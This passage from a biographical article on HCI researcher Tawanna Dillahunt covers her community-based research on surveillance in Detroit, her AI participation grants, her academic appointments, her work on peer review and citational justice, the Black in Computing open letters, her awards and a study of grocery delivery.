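Dillahunt also started from residents' own knowledge in her research with Alex Lu, who had worked on DreamGigs as a master's student and whose doctorate she co-advised. In 2021 the NSF gave them a $299,779 EAGER grant to study what community-informed surveillance for public safety might look like. University grants supported related work in which east-side residents used video to record their experiences of policing and safety. One of these grants, for $5,000, went entirely to the community partner.

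The team used photovoice, a method in which residents photograph their lives and interpret the pictures together, for *Shifting from Surveillance-as-Safety to Safety-through-Noticing*, which they presented at CHI in 2023. Photovoice resembles the photo-elicitation Dillahunt used in her 2009 study of home energy, but it gives participants a larger part in interpreting the pictures. Five of the paper's ten authors were community members. Its argument, summarized in the title, is that people should stop equating surveillance with safety and pay more attention to the safety that comes from residents noticing what goes on around them. The team also organized a public exhibition of the project and wrote a separate paper about what they learned from it.

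Photovoice can show what safety means to a particular group of people, but it isn't designed to measure how many residents want more police cameras. Lu, Dillahunt and three colleagues studied attitudes toward the technology more directly in *Perceptions of Policing Surveillance Technologies in Detroit* (2024), presented at FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The subtitle, *Moving Beyond "Better than Nothing,"* shows why support for surveillance can be hard to interpret. A resident who calls a camera better than nothing would count as a supporter in a yes-or-no poll, but may also mean that nobody has offered anything better. An objection to surveillance can be just as incomplete if it doesn't address the crime that made the camera seem worthwhile.

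### Work on AI

AI is a small part of Dillahunt's research, and most of her work on it concerns who gets to take part in decisions. In 2020 Google's Ethical AI research team gave her $15,000 for a project in which marginalized communities would imagine fairer digital economies. In 2023 she was a co-investigator on a $60,000 Google award for *Community-Driven Anticipation of AI Impacts*. On June 11, 2024, she spoke on a panel about ensuring stakeholder participation in the design and development of AI, at a National Academies workshop on managing AI risks. That year the NSF's program for the responsible design of technology awarded her $300,000 to plan collaboration between communities and researchers.

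Her plans for a visiting year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) connected AI with her work in Detroit. According to MIT's *Tawanna Dillahunt*, a profile from that year, she intended to teach marginalized communities about AI, robotics and blockchain and how these were changing work. Residents would then use design fiction, making up stories or objects from a possible future to discuss whether anyone would want to live in it. She also wanted to show how the computing field could work better with minority communities.

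In the January 2026 article by University of Michigan Poverty Solutions, Dillahunt divided digital inequality into three parts: access to technology, the skills to use it and the ability to turn those skills into something worthwhile, such as doing well at work. She said AI mattered "because the technology is changing so quickly" that the divide was widening.

Internet access in Detroit has improved. The same article reports that 24 percent of households had no internet access of any kind in 2019 and that 9.7 percent had none at home in 2024. If the divide is growing, it must be in what people can do online. That is plausible, because an owner who has no time to learn Canva will not have time to keep up with AI either. But AI could also narrow the divide. Most owners in the 2023 survey already took their questions to a search engine, and a chatbot can answer a question about a particular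 menu or website at midnight, when no tech worker is available. The article gives no figures on AI use that would show which effect is stronger.

### Visiting posts, promotion and Vanderbilt

Dillahunt worked remotely throughout 2022 as a visiting research consultant at Microsoft Research's Cambridge laboratory. That March she gave a Microsoft lecture, "Building with, not for," about community-led job projects.

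From September 2022 to July 2023 she was a fellow at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, where she lectured on how marginalized communities might shape digital futures. During the fellowship she co-advised the design and technology group of the Fellowships at Auschwitz for the Study of Professional Ethics program.

She went directly from Harvard to MIT, where she was a Martin Luther King Visiting Professor in the Department of Urban Studies and Planning from September 2023 to August 2024. MIT lists Catherine D'Ignazio, of the same department, and Fotini Christia, of the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, as her sponsors. Dillahunt spoke there about transportation, surveillance and climate, and gave a guest lecture on the photovoice project to a class on participatory research. The department suited her interest in how computing researchers could work with communities, because planners have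 long had to deal with residents who object to what experts propose.

Dillahunt returned to Michigan in August 2024 as director of UMSI's Master of Science in Information program, a post she held until 2026. She became a full professor in September 2025, five years after receiving tenure.

In fall 2026 she moved to Vanderbilt University as a professor in its new College of Connected Computing. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt names technology visionary Matthew Johnson-Roberson as its first dean* (2025), the computer science department and the Data Science Institute were to begin moving into the college on July 1, 2025. The college planned to admit its first new graduate students for the 2026–27 academic year.

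The Detroit program stayed at Michigan, but it is unclear whether Dillahunt still has a part in its funding. In August 2025 her curriculum vitae still listed the $1,419,769 NSF grant as current, with her as principal investigator, along with the 2024 planning grant and a $750,000 NSF grant for helping very small businesses. However, a copy of the NSF's award record for the largest grant, *The Community Tech Workers*, lists Hui, Kentaro Toyama and Mustafa Naseem as investigators, but not Dillahunt. The University of Michigan holds the award, so her colleagues there probably took it over when she left.

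## Professional service, mentoring and awards

Researchers in HCI run their own conferences and journals, mostly without pay, and Dillahunt has done this work since she was a doctoral student. She lists her first reviews for CHI in 2008. She was an associate chair for the conference in 2015, 2016 and 2018, and chaired a subcommittee in 2019 and 2020.

CHI receives too many papers for one committee, so it divides them among subcommittees that each cover part of the field. Authors choose a subcommittee when they submit. Its chairs recruit associate chairs and assign them papers. The associate chairs find outside reviewers and recommend decisions, and the subcommittee meets to settle the doubtful cases. A subcommittee chair seldom decides alone whether a paper gets in, but she influences the outcome, mainly by choosing the people who judge it and running their discussion. This influence matters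 because CHI accepted only about 24 percent of submissions in both of Dillahunt's years, and at that rate one unconvinced associate chair can easily get a good paper rejected. In Interaction Culture's *A Position on Peer Reviewing in HCI, part 1* (2012), a blogger had complained that "a very small number of people" held great power over a paper's fate, and that authors got only one chance.

Since 2020 Dillahunt has also been an associate editor of the journal *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. Associate editors find reviewers for manuscripts and recommend whether to accept them, reject them or ask for changes. She was panels chair for CSCW in 2018 and awards co-chair for CHI in 2021, and she has served on four NSF panels that reviewed grant proposals.

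### Fairness in peer review

On October 2, 2020, Dillahunt spoke to the ACM Council, the society's governing body, on "Combatting Subfield Bias" in the review process. She gave a talk with the same title to ACM's Publications Board in 2023. Subfield bias means holding a paper's area or method against it. For example, a reviewer who runs experiments might reject an interview study because fifteen people cannot represent a population, even if the study aimed to understand a problem rather than measure how common it was. Such bias is hard to prove from acceptance rates, because a subfield's low rate may result from unfair reviews or weaker papers.

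Dillahunt also co-wrote a panel proposal for CHI 2020 with six others. The proposal, *Transparency in Qualitative Research* (Sukumar, Avellino and colleagues, 2020), connected fairness in reviewing with how openly researchers report interviews, observations and similar work. CHI instructed authors at the time to make their work replicable, meaning that another team could repeat it. This standard suits a computer program or a lab experiment much better than the photovoice study in Detroit, because nobody can repeat that study's conversations with residents.

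Three of Dillahunt's co-authors on the panel, but not Dillahunt herself, helped write a more detailed remedy. In *Proposal for changes to the CHI reviewing guidelines*, Bjørn, Chevalier and colleagues proposed keeping replication as the standard for technical and quantitative papers and asking qualitative researchers for transparency instead. Qualitative researchers would have to explain how they chose participants, what assumptions they brought, and whether a conclusion came from a general pattern or a few striking cases.

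Transparency lets a reviewer find the right faults in a study, such as a lopsided choice of participants, though it doesn't make the study good. CHI 2022's *Equitable Reviewing Guide* recommended the panel's work to reviewers. Matching papers with suitable reviewers is still a problem. CHI 2027's *Finding the right reviewers* (2026) explains that a health intervention, a computational model and a theory paper need different expertise, and proposes new descriptors to help with the matching.

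In 2021 Dillahunt and seven others held a CHI workshop on changing peer review so that authors and reviewers would consider the possible future consequences of the research.

### Being Black in computing

In June 2020, after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, a group of Black computer scientists published an open letter to their field. Dillahunt and Odest Chadwicke Jenkins, a computer science professor at Michigan, were among those who started it. The group asked for an equal partnership in leading the field, according to the University of Michigan's *Black computer scientists, including U-M professors, call to dismantle racism* (2020). More than 700 people signed. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American research departments and laboratories, reprinted the demands in *Amplifying Resources for Inclusiveness in Computing* and encouraged its members to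 act on them.

In April 2021, the letter's initiators, Brown, Grandison, Burge, Jenkins and Dillahunt, followed up with *Reflections on Black in Computing* in Communications of the ACM, writing that they had seen "little real action beyond initial statements." Their two main claims were that mistreatment and disregard for their expertise push Black people out of computing, and that computing is not neutral, because people use its products in housing, lending, hiring and other areas in ways that deepen existing inequality.

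Their demands went further than those in the version CRA had reprinted, which addressed individuals, publicly funded organizations and professional communities. The 2021 article also called on universities to punish people who create a toxic environment and support those they harm, and on companies to drop policies that people use against Black employees. The article dismissed diversity figures and public statements that had not improved anyone's working life. It also called on professional communities to set up bodies that would collect data and check whether institutions were producing fair outcomes.

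This last proposal may be the most useful, because a review body with access to hiring and departure records could find out how many people leave because of mistreatment and which universities are worst. The article cannot show either, since it gives no figures of its own and relies on the experience of its authors and their colleagues, though that experience is good evidence that mistreatment happens.

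The same five people wrote a second article, "Reflecting on being black in computing," with Thomas, Erete and Rankin. It appeared later in 2021 in the ACM magazine *interactions* and argued that people whom discrimination does not affect directly should not stand by. Muhammad Adamu, a researcher at Lancaster University who writes as an African, published a reply, *What Are You Not Reading?*, arguing that putting one group's experience at the center may erase or demonize others. He thinks American accounts of "the black experience" leave too little room for ethnicity, religion, gender and class. He also doubts that emphasizing this experience will bring Black people much political or economic power.

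Adamu has a point about geography, because the April article is written on behalf of Black people in computing around the world, but the killings it lists and the laws it cites are American. However, he mainly criticizes critical race theory, which treats racism as built into institutions, and quotes the eight authors only in passing. He dismisses race theorists as "race hustlers" and spends much of the essay on the origins of Black American culture, neither of which helps decide whether a university should investigate a complaint. A body that checks hiring records doesn't need all Black people to have the same experience, and it could also record class or ethnicity.

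### Whose work gets cited

Dillahunt was one of 21 members of the Citational Justice Collective who wrote *Citational Justice and the Politics of Knowledge Production* (Ahmed, Bardzell and colleagues, 2022). They argued that HCI researchers overlook work by people outside the dominant countries, languages and institutions. By then this concern extended well beyond HCI, and Nature's *The rise of citational justice* (2022) described an emerging movement.

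Employers often use citations to judge researchers. One common measure is the h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times. According to Ahmed and colleagues, authors who want a paper accepted often cite work that the program committee is likely to know. This favors work from the United States and Britain, because about half of CHI's 2021 committee came from those two countries. That work then collects more citations and looks more important, which gives later authors even more reason to cite it.

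Language makes the problem worse. ACM publishes in English, and a researcher who relies on Google Scholar may never find a paper that exists only in Chinese. Even when the work is in English, colleagues may treat a study from Pakistan or Ecuador as a report on one country rather than a contribution to general theory.

The collective proposed translating research in both directions, helping non-native speakers edit their papers, and recording what each co-author did. They also wanted publishers to make it easier for authors, especially transgender authors, to change their names on old papers. They advised reading more carefully too, because a citation does not always help the person cited. Members had seen people cite work that called for the equal inclusion of autistic people in contexts where the opposite happened.

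Dillahunt often lists community members as co-authors, but the collective also warned that authorship can mean nothing to participants and can be exploitative if researchers use it to advertise the participants' support.

The article is better at explaining how the bias might work than at showing how large it is. If half of CHI's submissions also came from the United States and Britain, the committee would mirror the people who submit. Readers also use references to check claims, and a citation added only for balance doesn't help them do that. But the collective did not ask for quotas. If relevant work is missing because nobody searched for it, finding it would improve the paper and be fairer to the person whose work was missed.

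Students may be the easiest people to reach about citation practices. *Why Do We Need to Learn about Citational Practices?* (2023), a follow-up based on a panel and workshops, describes students whose computing courses had never explicitly taught them how to choose what to cite.

### Students and postdocs

Dillahunt told ACM in 2022 that departments could attract more students from excluded groups by being more accessible to their communities and focusing more on problems that affect society. She said her uncle, an engineer, had been accessible in this way, so she had not felt shut out of the field herself. She also thought computing had too little community-based research and asked how many of her colleagues had ever talked to users with no connection to academia.

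By August 2025, three doctoral students Dillahunt had advised or co-advised had finished their degrees. One was Alex Lu, her co-author on DreamGigs and the Detroit surveillance studies. He wrote his master's thesis on designing for empowerment, completed his doctorate in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at Rutgers University. She was the formal lead on several of the grants that paid for his research.

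Shruti Sannon, a postdoctoral fellow with Dillahunt from 2022 to 2023, worked on the photovoice study with Lu. She later became technology policy director at the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington. Julie Hui, Dillahunt's partner on the community tech worker project, joined the UMSI faculty.

### Awards for a career

In June 2020 Dillahunt became an inaugural recipient of the Skip Ellis Early Career Award, from CRA's committee on widening participation in computing research. UMSI's *Dillahunt receives Skip Ellis Early Career award* (2020) explains that the award goes to someone from an underrepresented group who has done significant research and served the profession, especially through outreach. Clarence "Skip" Ellis was the first African American to earn a doctorate in computer science. Dillahunt had met him in Boulder in 2007, the year she started her own doctorate, and said his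 career advice was key to what followed. She asked people to remember him when they used Google Docs or other collaboration tools, the kind of technology he had studied.

ACM made her a Distinguished Member in 2021, a grade for experienced members with significant achievements. The citation was for "outstanding engineering contributions to computing." She had been an engineer, and she is an inventor on four IBM patents, on subjects including navigation and mobile messaging.

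She has been a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences since 2015. The academy gives this title to promising young scientists it invites to symposia with researchers from other fields. Her other honors include a Best Paper award at DIS in 2023 for work from the photovoice project, honorable mentions at CHI, CSCW, DIS and UbiComp, and awards from UMSI and Detroit's Eastside Community Network for her work with communities.

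### A prize for one paper

Dillahunt's best-known paper prize is a Best Paper award at CHI 2019 for a study of whether grocery delivery could help people who live far from good food and have trouble getting to a store. The award goes to about one percent of papers.

In *Online Grocery Delivery Services*, Dillahunt, Simioni and Xu (2019) describe a pilot experiment with 20 people in low-income areas with poor transportation. They randomly assigned some participants to use an online delivery service for a month, while a control group kept their grocery receipts. They also interviewed participants. They concluded that delivery was a workable way to get healthy food to such areas if people could afford it.

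A one-month study of twenty people can show that a service is usable, but not that it improves a neighborhood's diet. The service's credit card requirement was another obstacle. In UMSI's *Can online grocery delivery services address food deserts*, Dillahunt suggested that a community center could combine its neighbors' orders, receive the delivery and take cash. Residents would again use an app through a trusted local organization.

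The payment problem has since shrunk. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported that the US government started a pilot in 2019 that let people spend food assistance online, and expanded it to nearly every state during the pandemic. However, food assistance does not cover delivery fees.

Later evidence from Detroit fits the 2019 conclusion fairly well. The University of Michigan's *Potential of grocery delivery services to increase food access in Detroit* reports that 39 percent of Detroiters have used online grocery delivery, and that use is higher among people who receive food assistance or have more trouble with transportation. So the service reaches many of the people Dillahunt had in mind. But *From Aisles to Doorsteps* (Benson and Lundy, 2025), the report that figure comes from, found that high costs still keep many residents from using it.
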